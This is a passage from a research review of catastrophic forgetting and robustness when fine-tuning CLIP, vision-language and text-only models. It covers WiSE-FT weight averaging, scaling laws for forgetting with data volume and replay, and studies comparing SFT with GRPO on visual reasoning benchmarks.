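| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8 | 79.5 | 77.7 | 1.8 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.3 points but eliminated all of the effective robustness. Average accuracy on the other shifted sets fell by 4.8 points. Averaging the weights raised that average above the base model's level and slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet.

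It is surprising that averaging works, because averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random weights usually produces a network no better than chance. The fine-tuned CLIP model started from the base model's weights, and accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the two models' weights. Wortsman and colleagues leave open why this happens.

They also found that accuracy on the original test set predicts robustness poorly. Changing the learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 points, but accuracy on shifted images by as much as 8 points. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, likewise found that more update steps or a higher learning rate improved CLIP's performance on its target photographs but worsened it on other kinds of image. In one experiment, fine-tuning raised accuracy on photographs from 82.5%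 to 88.5% and lowered it on sketches from 56.9% to 50.6%.

Later methods have improved little on WiSE-FT where the base model is already strong. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on a smaller CLIP model and four shifted versions of ImageNet. WiSE-FT averaged 64.4% accuracy, plain fine-tuning 59.1% and the best newer method 64.6%. The benefit of robust fine-tuning depends on the architecture. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) tested four CLIP models and found that most robust fine-tuning methods beat plain fine-tuning under shift, but none fully recovered the base models' accuracy across all the architectures.

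### When the base model cannot do the task

WiSE-FT moves the tuned model back towards the base model, so it should help less when the base model does poorly on the task. Morelli and colleagues tested this on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs whose test images come from camera locations absent from training. On a measure that weights all species equally, the base model scored 11.0, plain fine-tuning 35.6, and WiSE-FT 30.8 with $\alpha = 0.5$. Morelli and colleagues took the plain fine-tuning figure from another paper, so that comparison is shaky. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.8, which gives the weak base model less influence, improved WiSE-FT's score to 33.1. With a larger CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues had found that WiSE-FT at $\alpha = 0.5$ beat plain fine-tuning by 6.2 points on this dataset.

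In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) taught models that could already control a robot one new task from roughly 50 to 100 demonstrations. Interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights preserved the models' general skills and gave success rates about 40% higher than the best earlier methods on unseen variations of the task, such as new objects or camera angles.

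Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, instead interpolated linearly between the weights of PaliGemma, a vision-language model that cannot control a robot, and those of a robot-control model derived from it. The robot model completed 70% to 88% of tasks in three test suites, but mixtures weighted 30%, 50% or 70% toward it completed none. The 50% mixture was also worse than PaliGemma at answering questions about images, with 21.7% accuracy against 53.8%. The base model's lack of robot-control skill may not be the only reason the mixtures failed, since turning a language model into a robot controller probably also changes the weights more than teaching a robot one extra task.

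### Shifts in questions and answers

CLIP experiments test shifts in images, but users of a generative model can also change the question. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune PaliGemma for 10 epochs on 443,752 training questions from VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs. They then tested it on nine other collections. The table shows its accuracy, in percent, on six of them.

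| Difference from VQAv2 | Test set | Base | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | VQAv2 validation | 54.42 | 86.29 | 71.36 |
| Image: an irrelevant object removed | IV-VQA | 63.95 | 94.43 | 85.06 |
| Image: a relevant object removed, so the answer changes | CV-VQA | 44.72 | 69.36 | 64.55 |
| Question: different wording | VQA-Rephrasings | 50.10 | 78.90 | 66.42 |
| Answer: different frequencies for each type of question | VQA-CP | 54.29 | 86.21 | 70.89 |
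| New sources, outside knowledge needed | OK-VQA | 28.60 | 48.30 | 42.35 |
| New sources, users' own photographs, often poor | VizWiz | 16.84 | 22.92 | 22.41 |

An answer shift tests whether a model has learned to guess from the type of question. If the answer to most "how many" questions in training is "2", a model can score well without counting, but only on test sets with similar answer frequencies.

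Fine-tuning raised accuracy on every test set, and applying WiSE-FT then lowered it. The CLIP results were the opposite. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning PaliGemma keeps the structure and training objective used in pretraining, while the usual way of fine-tuning CLIP discards the text encoder and changes the loss.

The weak starting point is at least as important. In the same study, fine-tuning the generative model LLaVA-7B on a tenth of the data raised its VQAv2 accuracy from 3.27% to 72.49%. The starting score was probably that low because the model gave answers in the wrong form, as Chameleon may have. The scoring counts matches with short human answers, so learning to reply in a word or two would raise accuracy on all of these sets and could hide a loss of robustness. PaliGemma's accuracy did rise unevenly, by 32 points on VQAv2 but only 18 on average on the three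 sets whose images and questions both came from new sources.

Huang and colleagues also used the fine-tuned model's internal vectors to measure how far test inputs were from the training data. Among the inputs most distant overall, 46% combined a familiar image with an unfamiliar question and 10% the reverse. These shares depend on the researchers' choice of cutoffs, but they suggest that testing for image shift alone would miss much of what users change.

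### Crossing images with questions

Li and colleagues tested the two kinds of input shift separately. They converted ImageNet into multiple-choice questions, all worded "What is the class of this image?" To make the questions difficult, they used CLIP to find the five wrong labels closest to each image and randomly chose three as the wrong options. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for one epoch of roughly 1.28 million examples, or about 80,000 steps at batch size 16.

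The tests combined familiar or new images with familiar or new questions. The results below are percentages before and after fine-tuning the whole language model at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with the vision encoder and projector frozen.

| | Familiar question: name the class | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | ImageNet: 80.11 → 91.37; ImageNetV2: 75.29 → 86.72 | ImageWikiQA: 53.35 → 42.95 |
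| New images | Flowers, everyday objects and cars: 86.80 → 87.87 | MMMU and VMCBench: 61.82 → 60.31 |

Three of the four combinations improved or barely changed. The exception is ImageWikiQA, which pairs ImageNet photographs with questions that require outside knowledge, such as an animal's habitat.

Li and colleagues also varied which part of the model they trained and how fast they trained it. The next table shows final accuracy on the target task and, for new images, the change from the base model in percentage points.

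| Part trained and learning rate | Target accuracy | Familiar questions, new images | New questions, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, all weights, $10^{-5}$ | 91.56 | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Language model, all weights, $10^{-6}$ | 91.37 | +1.06 | −1.51 |
| Language model, LoRA, $10^{-4}$ | 91.08 | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder, $10^{-5}$ | 91.08 | −9.90 | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder, $10^{-6}$ | 90.96 | −1.36 | +0.49 |
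| Projector, $10^{-5}$ | 89.68 | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Projector, $10^{-6}$ | 86.86 | +0.26 | +0.05 |

The paper labels the third column as new questions on familiar images, which is almost certainly a mistake. ImageWikiQA is the only test of that kind, and its score fell by 10.40 points in the run where the column shows +1.06. That gain instead matches the rise from 86.80% to 87.87% for familiar questions on new images. Anyone relying on the label would wrongly conclude that a low learning rate prevents the drop on new questions about familiar images, the one problem it left unsolved.

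At the higher learning rate, the language model's accuracy on new questions about new images fell 33.64 points to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its target accuracy was only 0.19 points above that of the low-rate run, so this drop could not be detected from target accuracy alone.

### The class-name test

To find out why accuracy on ImageWikiQA fell after fine-tuning, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the object in the photograph. A question about where an animal lives, for instance, would include the animal's name as an option. The base model's accuracy fell from 53.25% to 42.05%, so the name misled even that model on some questions. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 42.95% to 5.55%, far below chance, because it systematically chose the class name, as it had been trained to do on 1.28 million examples.

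Li and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the training task and was ignoring the question rather than losing knowledge. The test is good evidence of this habit, which resembles the bias towards numbers in models trained to count. It explains the original loss less directly, because the ordinary ImageWikiQA questions do not offer the class name as an option, so choosing it cannot account for the first 10 points lost. The model may have picked whichever option it associated most closely with the name, or it may also have lost some knowledge.

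The mixing experiment supports the first possibility. Li and colleagues kept the number of steps at 80,000 but drew half the examples from another dataset. Adding flower photographs with the same kind of classification question helped ImageWikiQA only marginally. Adding questions about text in images helped more, and LLaVA-665K, a broad set of visual instructions, helped most. The flower run also halved the number of ImageNet examples, so less training on ImageNet cannot explain the larger gains from the other two datasets. Questions about text in images are also unlikely to teach a model where animals live. Still, varied training could protect knowledge as well as prevent a habit, so the experiment does not fully separate the two possibilities.

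When LLaVA-665K made up half of the mixture, accuracy on the target task stayed within about one point of the accuracy from training on ImageNet alone. Raising LLaVA-665K's share to 70% brought no further gain on ImageWikiQA.

### Is forgetting "largely not a problem"?

Li and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting is "largely not a problem" for these models. Their other experiments give this claim some support. At the low learning rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its score on new questions about new images, while LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 3.72 points. Fine-tuning on surgical video frames raised accuracy on that task from 25.61% to 51.33% and lowered scores elsewhere by 0.26 points. After 80,000 steps on open-ended pathology questions, the 3B model lost 3.44 points on MMMU's validation questions and 1.00 on VMCBench.

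They also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on five subjects in sequence, from satellite images to finance, without replaying earlier examples. At the end of the sequence, ordinary LoRA scored 26.75% on satellite images, a result they took from earlier work. Their own run, which trained all weights at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, scored 79.10%. This shows that a low learning rate can protect recently taught skills, but the benchmark does not measure general ability.

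The exception is more serious than the claim implies, because people who fine-tune a model on one kind of image are likely to ask other questions about the same kind of image. A hospital that trains a model to name cells may next want to know whether a cell looks damaged. With familiar images and new kinds of questions like this, a low learning rate was not enough, and the data had to change as well.

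The tests also miss some kinds of output shift, because the main experiments used multiple-choice questions for both training and testing, with instructions to answer with a single letter. Li and colleagues chose this format to keep formatting errors out of the results, but the model never had to write a caption or copy text from a page. Zhu and colleagues tested other forms of answer and found large losses, but they also trained Qwen2.5-VL at twice the learning rate that proved harmful in Li and colleagues' study, so the two studies are compatible. A low learning rate prevents much of the damage, but testing a single answer format leaves part of the remaining risk unmeasured.

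There is even less evidence on data volume. Li and colleagues report target accuracy for four fractions of the ImageNet questions. Before fine-tuning, target accuracy was 80.11%.

| Fraction of the data | Approximate examples | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Learning rate $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 3,200 | 82.03 | 81.82 |
| 2.5% | 32,000 | 86.99 | 87.46 |
| 25% | 320,000 | 90.18 | 89.08 |
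| 100% | 1,280,000 | 91.42 | 91.60 |

The lower learning rate learned the target task about as well at every size, but the table gives no scores on other tasks, so it doesn't show whether forgetting grew with the data. The four rows come from only two training schedules, one of 2,000 steps for the smaller fractions and one of 80,000 for the larger. The number of examples and steps grew together, and the smallest fraction corresponds to 200 steps, when the learning rate had only just finished warming up.

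## How forgetting grows with the amount of fine-tuning data

The most precise measurements of how forgetting grows with data come from text-only models. Two studies have fitted formulas for this growth, one using update steps and the other using distinct tokens. Only a few experiments with vision-language models vary the amount of data, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a formula fitted to these models.

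### Forgetting during a single run

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a text-only assistant, with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256. The training data was either OpenOrca, which consists of instructions answered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or news articles that appeared after the model's pretraining. Each run lasted 260 steps of 32 examples and repeated none, so the number of distinct examples grew in proportion to the number of steps, up to 8,320.

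Kalajdzievski measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss on Wikipedia text, using the base model's predicted next token as the target instead of the real one. This picks up changes that cancel out in a test score. For example, after 200 steps on OpenOrca, accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the tuned model agreed with the base model on 67.2% of the answers. The measure also counts corrected mistakes as forgetting, so it more closely measures output shift than lost ability.

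Forgetting rose almost in a straight line as the fine-tuning loss fell. Each drop of 0.1 in that loss went with a rise in forgetting of about 0.17 on OpenOrca and 0.11 on the news articles, and the line explained 94.5% and 97.4% of the variation. In terms of the number of tuned parameters $P$ and update steps $S$, the fitted law has the form

$$L_f = s - c\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{S}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho},$$

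where the other letters are positive constants fitted to each dataset. As $S$ grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting $L_f$ rises, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling that depends on $P$. Tuning more parameters raises the ceiling. This law fits only slightly better than the straight line, which suggests that steps and parameters matter mainly because they lower the fine-tuning loss.

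The base model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests. Even with the smallest adapter, at rank 8, it refused only 24 after training on the news articles and 16 after training on OpenOrca.

Kalajdzievski concluded that neither early stopping nor tuning fewer parameters can avoid forgetting at a given level of target performance. But the experiments varied only the dataset, the rank and the number of steps. Joshi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size. Two of their runs on a text-only Qwen model differed by 1.03 points on the new task, tool use, but by 9.27 points in general ability. Both runs lasted two epochs. The run that forgot less used smaller batches and therefore took more update steps, so the step count alone can't determine forgetting.

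Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same in very small text-only models. They trained models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish until all reached the same loss. Lower learning rates required proportionally more steps but caused less forgetting. This benefit levelled off at very low rates. A law that predicts forgetting from the number of steps therefore applies only to the learning rate at which it was measured.

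### A law for the amount of data

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, varied the number of distinct tokens directly. They pretrained five text-only models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 12 kinds of text, including arXiv papers, mathematics problems, e-mails and Wikipedia. For each kind they used five amounts of data, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and five proportions of replayed pretraining data, from none to 5%. That makes 1,500 runs. The law they fitted is

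$$L_{pt} = L_{pt}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $L_{pt}$ is the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning, and $L_{pt}^0$ the same loss before it. Their difference is the measure of forgetting.
- $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens.
- $N$ is the number of parameters in the model.
- $p$ is the proportion of pretraining data in the fine-tuning mixture, so $p = 0.01$ means 1% replay.
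- $\beta$ sets how fast forgetting grows with data, and $\alpha$ how fast it falls with model size.
- $B$ sets how much replay helps. It enters the formula as if replay made the model larger.
- $A$ sets the overall scale, and $E$ is a constant increase that depends on neither data nor model size.

Bethune and colleagues fitted $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each kind of text. They attribute $E$, which is 0.05 or 0.06 in every case, to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with the rate lowered almost to zero, and fine-tuning at a higher, constant rate undoes part of the benefit of lowering it, even if the new data is more of the same pretraining text. That part of the increase therefore has little to do with the target task.

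### Why early stopping doesn't prevent it

Every measurement in this law comes from the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on the target text. During fine-tuning, that loss falls, then rises as the model starts to memorise its training examples. Stopping at its lowest point is standard practice and might seem to protect the model from overtraining.

Early stopping prevents overfitting to the target data, but it ends training later when there is more data. For the two smallest models, each step processed 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A run without replay therefore gets through 300,000 tokens in about 9 steps and then begins to repeat them, whereas 30 million tokens last for about 916 steps. Memorisation sets in later with the larger set, so the best checkpoint comes after more updates. The loss on pretraining text rises throughout the run, but the stopping rule uses only the target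 loss, so a model trained on more data drifts further before training ends.

The law therefore describes training runs that stop at that point. Training for a fixed number of epochs may go well past the bottom of the curve on a small dataset, and the model would then forget more than the law predicts. The law also doesn't predict what happens if the number of steps stays fixed while the number of distinct examples grows.

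### Working the numbers

For a given model and replay share, ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies the middle term by $10^{\beta}$. Replaying a share $p$ of pretraining data divides that term by $(1+Bp)^{\alpha}$. For arXiv, where $B = 544$ and $\alpha = 0.74$, 1% replay divides it by $(1 + 5.44)^{0.74} \approx 4.0$.

| Fine-tuning text | $\beta$ | Effect of ten times the data | Effect of 1% replay | Effect of a model ten times larger |
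|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.44 | × 2.75 | ÷ 28 | ÷ 5.5 |
| arXiv papers | 0.30 | × 2.0 | ÷ 4.0 | ÷ 5.5 |
| Wikipedia | 0.10 | × 1.26 | ÷ 2.0 | ÷ 3.4 |

Across all 12 kinds of text, $\beta$ ranges from 0.10 to 0.48, so a tenfold increase in data multiplies the term by at most about 3. Forgetting grows with data, but each added example contributes less than the one before. The exponent is lowest for Wikipedia and a collection of web pages, which both resemble the pretraining text. Bethune and colleagues describe the mathematics problems, by contrast, as very different from it. Training shift thus seems to affect both how much forgetting occurs and how steeply it grows with data.

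The multipliers apply only to the middle term. The next table gives the total predicted increase in loss for arXiv, including $E = 0.06$. These figures could be off by up to about a fifth because the published exponents are rounded to two decimals.

| Distinct arXiv tokens | 41M parameters, no replay | 41M, 1% replay | 1.27B parameters, no replay | 1.27B, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
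| 3 million | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 30 million | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

A loss increase of 0.68 means that the probability the model assigns to the true next token falls by about half, on a geometric average. For the largest model, it falls by about 10%. With 1% replay, the smallest model has the same loss after 30 million tokens as it would have after 300,000 without replay.

The law's average error is 0.49%. When fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the pretraining loss of the two larger models at 9 and 30 million tokens with an average error of 0.83%. However, these errors are percentages of the total loss. If that loss is about 3, an error of 0.5% is 0.015, slightly more than the 0.012 that the middle term contributes for the largest model at 300,000 arXiv tokens. The law therefore predicts a large model's total loss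 much more precisely than its forgetting.

Loss on web text is also only a proxy for general ability, and it may barely rise when a change in answer format sharply lowers a benchmark score.

### Does forgetting shrink with model size?

The part of the law that divides by $N$ has less support from other studies than the part that grows with $D$. Bethune and colleagues pretrained every model on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so model size and amount of pretraining increased together. Marek and colleagues varied the two separately and found that both affect forgetting. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones pretrained to the same loss, but models of the same size forgot more if they had been pretrained for longer. They attribute the second result to longer-pretrained models having less spare capacity.

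Model size often has little or no effect on forgetting in larger text-only models. *RL's Razor* compares Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning on science questions. The larger models started with better general ability but lost about as much of it in reaching high accuracy on the new task. *CapTrack* (2026), an evaluation of forgetting across many capabilities, reports no consistent relation between forgetting and model size, except in a few cases such as citing sources, where small models lost more. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) fits a different law to continued pretraining, in which the term for distribution shift does not change with model size.

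Some of the disagreement may come from what each study holds constant. *RL's Razor* measures how much general ability a model loses in reaching a given accuracy, whereas Bethune and colleagues let each model train to its own best validation loss. Kalajdzievski mentions earlier work in which larger models forgot more, and suggests this was because they fitted the fine-tuning data better. The $N$ in this formula is not a good enough reason to assume that a large vision-language model is safe from forgetting.

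### Raising the volume from one source

Comparisons between small and large datasets often change the data source too. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, first compared text-only models fine-tuned on 117,000 sentence pairs with the same models fine-tuned on 54 million. Forgetting was much worse with the larger set, and some specialised translation models almost completely lost the ability to translate in directions missing from the fine-tuning data. But the two sets also differed in quality and languages.

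They therefore drew three samples from the larger set, which pairs English with Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. The sample sizes below are per language pair, so the full training sets were several times larger. At 12,000 sentences, most of the untrained directions scored about the same as before. At 120,000, many had started to decline, especially translation into languages absent from the training data, and at 1.2 million the forgetting was severe. Because the sizes are ten times apart, the decline could have begun anywhere between 12,000 and 120,000.

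Such an onset is compatible with loss following a smooth law. When every training example has English on one side, a model can learn to output English for Malay input. At first, this makes English only slightly more likely when someone asks for Tagalog. Once English becomes more likely than Tagalog, the output switches to English and the score collapses.

The form of the instruction also changed the outcome when the amount of data stayed the same. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, naming the target language either in an ordinary sentence or with a special token. When the model translated into a language absent from training, its score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, rose from 64.0 to 65.3 with sentences but fell to 60.9 with tokens. Any threshold for data volume would therefore depend on the prompt format. LoRA gave no clear advantage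 over full fine-tuning.

Results from reasoning training agree at the low end of the range of dataset sizes. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) finds little forgetting in text-only models of 7 to 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained for a few passes on small sets of reasoning examples.

Fine-tuning may also mask an ability long before the model loses it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences generated without some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output, but if a sequence already contained such a rule, they could still use it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after much longer fine-tuning. If larger models behave similarly, the early part of a forgetting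 curve would mostly reflect changes in what the models tend to output, and lost abilities would appear later.

### A thousandfold range is missing, but a hundredfold one exists

The most direct test on a vision-language model is *Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 visual-reasoning examples. Each example shows a sequence of images with rendered everyday objects and asks, for instance, whether two objects seen at different times belong to the same category. The researchers froze the vision encoder and trained with rank-8 LoRA for 10 epochs, so the number of steps grew in proportion to the data. They tested the model on MMBench and MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, before and after training. Forgetting $F$ in the table is the drop in the average of these two scores.

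| Training examples | Hardest location tasks | MMBench | MMMU-Pro | Forgetting $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 29.3 | 82.85 | 34.36 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 39.0 | 83.41 | 33.70 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 66.0 | 83.63 | 33.83 | −0.13 |
| 100,000 | 73.7 | 83.30 | 34.94 | −0.52 |

Accuracy on the hardest location tasks rose by 44 points, and there was no sign that forgetting grew with the amount of data. MMMU-Pro dipped by about half a point at the two smaller sizes and then rose above its starting level. Weng and colleagues give no margins of error for these two benchmarks, and changes this small could be due to chance.

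Weng and colleagues trained gently, with a peak learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-5}$, less than half the LoRA rate at which Li and colleagues saw a drop of about 3 points on new questions about new images. The scoring may also have hidden some forgetting. Weng and colleagues describe passing each benchmark response to a second language model, which picked out the final answer. This would hide many changes in answer format, and neither benchmark requires the model to write captions or copy text from a page.

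More data did hurt performance on tests closer to the target task. In one group of tests, the model has to find an object by its position while ignoring others in the same image. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 82.1% with 1,000 examples, then fell to 80.0% with 10,000 and 75.4% with 100,000. Accuracy also ended below its peak on tests where the model finds the object by category. A developer who checked only general benchmarks and the hardest training-like tasks would have missed these declines.

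### Training curves for InternVL

In *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked average benchmark scores while fine-tuning two 8-billion-parameter InternVL models. They trained all the weights on a broad collection of 3.2 million single-image examples. The average rose at first and then became unstable, which they interpret as overfitting and catastrophic forgetting. They report that the average covers 18 benchmarks, although the figure caption gives 10.

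The curves show progress within a single run rather than finished runs on different amounts of data, so they are weak evidence about the effect of dataset size. The run also used generalist fine-tuning, which can improve a model's performance more than it can reduce it.

The final scores support this. The newer model, InternVL2.5, improved on 15 of 18 benchmarks, including MMBench (72.7 to 80.6). Its scores fell on the outside-knowledge test OK-VQA (43.4 to 39.8), a test of simple geometric perception (36.4 to 33.9) and a test of whether the model relies on the image over its prior knowledge (18.3 to 17.8). The older InternVL2 also scored lower on OK-VQA and the geometric test after fine-tuning. The losses were confined to a few abilities, and an average over all 18 benchmarks would show only a large gain.

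Sun and colleagues propose adding learned noise to the visual information inside the model during training. With this change, the average rose more steadily and InternVL2.5 kept its OK-VQA score, at 43.6.

### Scaled adaptation in BidirLM

In *BidirLM*, Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues (2026) built a family of encoders, one of which takes text, images and audio. They measured forgetting in an earlier, text-only stage, where they trained two small left-to-right language models on English text to use context from both directions. They trained on 10 billion tokens, then extended this to 30 billion and tested other skills along the way.

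By the end of training, the model based on Gemma had lost 7.0 points on Arabic document retrieval and 2.0 on a test of Arabic inference, relative to its scores at 10 billion tokens. The model based on Qwen had lost 1.5 points in mathematics and 2.0 in code search. Additional data from a single domain was still weakening skills in others at a scale a thousand times larger than Bethune and colleagues' largest dataset, though the change in how the models read text makes this an unusual kind of fine-tuning.

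Averaging the adapted weights equally with the original model's recovered much of the loss. Compared with the unmerged models, this raised Gemma's scores on Arabic inference and code by about 6 points and Qwen's mathematics scores by about 4. Replacing 20% of the English text with a mixture of other languages, mathematics and code also helped, and combining the two methods worked best. Boizard and colleagues added vision afterwards by merging in the weights of a vision-language model, so these figures do not measure how much visual ability such training would erase.

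### What a law for vision-language models would need

One obstacle to fitting such a law is measuring forgetting. Bethune and colleagues could compute the loss on pretraining data because they had pretrained the models themselves, but most developers of open models keep that data private. Kalajdzievski's measure needs only the base model's predictions, so researchers could apply it to any collection of images and questions. Another obstacle is the number of training runs required. Each set of constants in the text-only law was fitted using 125 runs, whereas Weng and colleagues trained on three amounts of data.

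The formula itself might also have to change. Its constants are all positive, so it always predicts some forgetting, and more as data grows. It could not describe a model whose general scores improve slightly with more fine-tuning data, as Qwen2.5-VL's did between 1,000 and 100,000 examples.

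## When more data lowers accuracy on the target task

Several studies report that adding fine-tuning data can lower accuracy on the task the data is meant to teach. Most of them measured this decline on benchmarks from other sources, not on held-out examples from the training source. A lower score on an outside benchmark may mean that the model has become worse at the skill, or only that it has overfitted to its training set.

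### A fivefold increase in reasoning examples

Chen and colleagues report the largest decline. They fine-tuned four Qwen models on VLAA-Thinking, a collection of visual questions with worked solutions, and tested them on six benchmarks of mathematical and logical reasoning about images. The table gives the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | Average of six benchmarks |
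|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.8 |
| 25,000 solutions | 21.6 |
| 55,000 solutions with phrases such as "wait" or "double-check" | 21.3 |
| 126,000 solutions | 12.7 |

Across all four models, scores fell by an average of 32.2% of their starting value with 25,000 examples and 47.0% with 126,000. With 126,000 examples, the loss was similar across model sizes, at 45.4% for the two 7B models and 47.2% for the two smaller ones.

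The 55,000 solutions form a separate set. Chen and colleagues took phrases of self-correction as a sign that a question was hard, and kept solutions containing them out of the other two sets. Training on the 55,000 solutions lowered accuracy about as much as training on 25,000 ordinary ones, so the number of examples alone does not determine the drop.

The way the solutions were generated also matters, because their reasoning could draw only on what image captions and other text mentioned. GPT-4o wrote a detailed caption for most of the images. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, then received the caption and the question and wrote out its reasoning as if it had seen the image. Another model removed references to the caption, and a final check discarded solutions with wrong answers.

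Most of the questions were not mathematical. About a fifth of the 126,413 examples came from the two mathematics collections, 37% from collections of everyday photographs and 27% from figures in scientific papers. The researchers left a large geometry collection out of the SFT data because its captions repeatedly described things that were not in the images. The data was meant to teach step-by-step visual reasoning in general, but the benchmarks test one demanding form of it.

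### Problems with the comparison

The two sets differed in composition as well as size, because Chen and colleagues chose the solutions with the highest perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) for the smaller one. This choice could bias the comparison in either direction. If a model learns more from high-perplexity solutions, a random 25,000 would have scored below 21.6, and the gap to the larger set would shrink. The random sample would have scored higher, and the gap would grow, if high-perplexity solutions damage the model more.

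In one training run on the smaller set, Qwen2-VL-7B's loss spiked and the model collapsed, so the researchers repeated the run until they got a normal loss curve and tested that version. This doesn't affect the figures for the 3B model, but it may make the smaller set look safer than it is in the average over four models.

The most serious problem is that the evaluation limits every response to 800 tokens. The fine-tuned models reason before they answer, so a model that reasons for too long is cut off before it gives an answer. Chen and colleagues describe the reasoning that models learn from SFT as prolonged and hesitant, but they don't report how many responses reached the limit.

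Some of the low scores seem to reflect missing answers more than bad reasoning. On WeMath and DynaMath, two of the harder benchmarks, the decline averaged 97.9% for the two Qwen2.5-VL models, compared with 28.6% across all four models on MathVision and MathVerse. A model that rarely finishes its answers will score close to zero, while one that reasons badly will still get some questions right, as the base model did. Truncation is only a possible cause, and WeMath's strict scoring rule also lowers scores.

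A further experiment suggests that SFT did improve performance on questions like those in the training set. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, either directly or after SFT on 5,000 or 10,000 solutions, using questions from mostly the same sources. At the start of GRPO, the average reward was about 0.20 for the model with 10,000 SFT examples and 0.05 for the model without SFT. Part of this difference is due to formatting, because an answer gets no reward if the scoring program cannot extract it.

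The advantage was gone by the end of GRPO, when the model without SFT scored about 0.5 and the model with SFT scored about 0.35. The model without SFT also did better on the six benchmarks. However, increasing the number of SFT examples from 5,000 to 10,000 slightly improved the benchmark results, so more data was not always worse, even in this study.

### The same models improve on other data

In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained the same four Qwen models on about 50,000 worked solutions and got the opposite result. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks that Chen and colleagues also used.

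| Model | Base | After SFT on 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 |

The 2B model lost 1.7 points on MathVision, the only drop among the 16 individual scores. GRPO after SFT raised the average further for all four models, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that SFT harmed later GRPO training.

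The two studies report very different average scores for the 3B base model (41.5 and 31.8), mostly because they include different tests and score them differently. Their base scores on MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse agree to within two points. On WeMath, the same base model scored 52.6 in one study and 22.9 in the other, which used a stricter scoring rule. The studies therefore found fairly similar starting performance but different effects from training.

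Yu and colleagues also varied the amount of data, this time with random subsets. They reduced the number of epochs as the subsets grew. The step counts below are calculated from their batch size of 128.

| Distinct examples | Epochs | Approximate update steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 78 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 156 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 391 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 469 |
| 20,000 | 3 | 469 |

With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, SFT beat GRPO on every model. SFT on 2,000 examples did about as well as GRPO on 20,000. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off or declined slightly.

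That slight decline is the closest this study comes to showing harm from added data. Extra update steps cannot have caused it, because the runs on 10,000 and 20,000 examples took the same number of steps. The model therefore saw each example half as often in the larger run. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition helps text-only models learn long reasoning, and it may help here too. A run with 20,000 examples and six epochs would have shown whether the decline came from the extra examples or from the reduced repetition.

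### What could explain the difference

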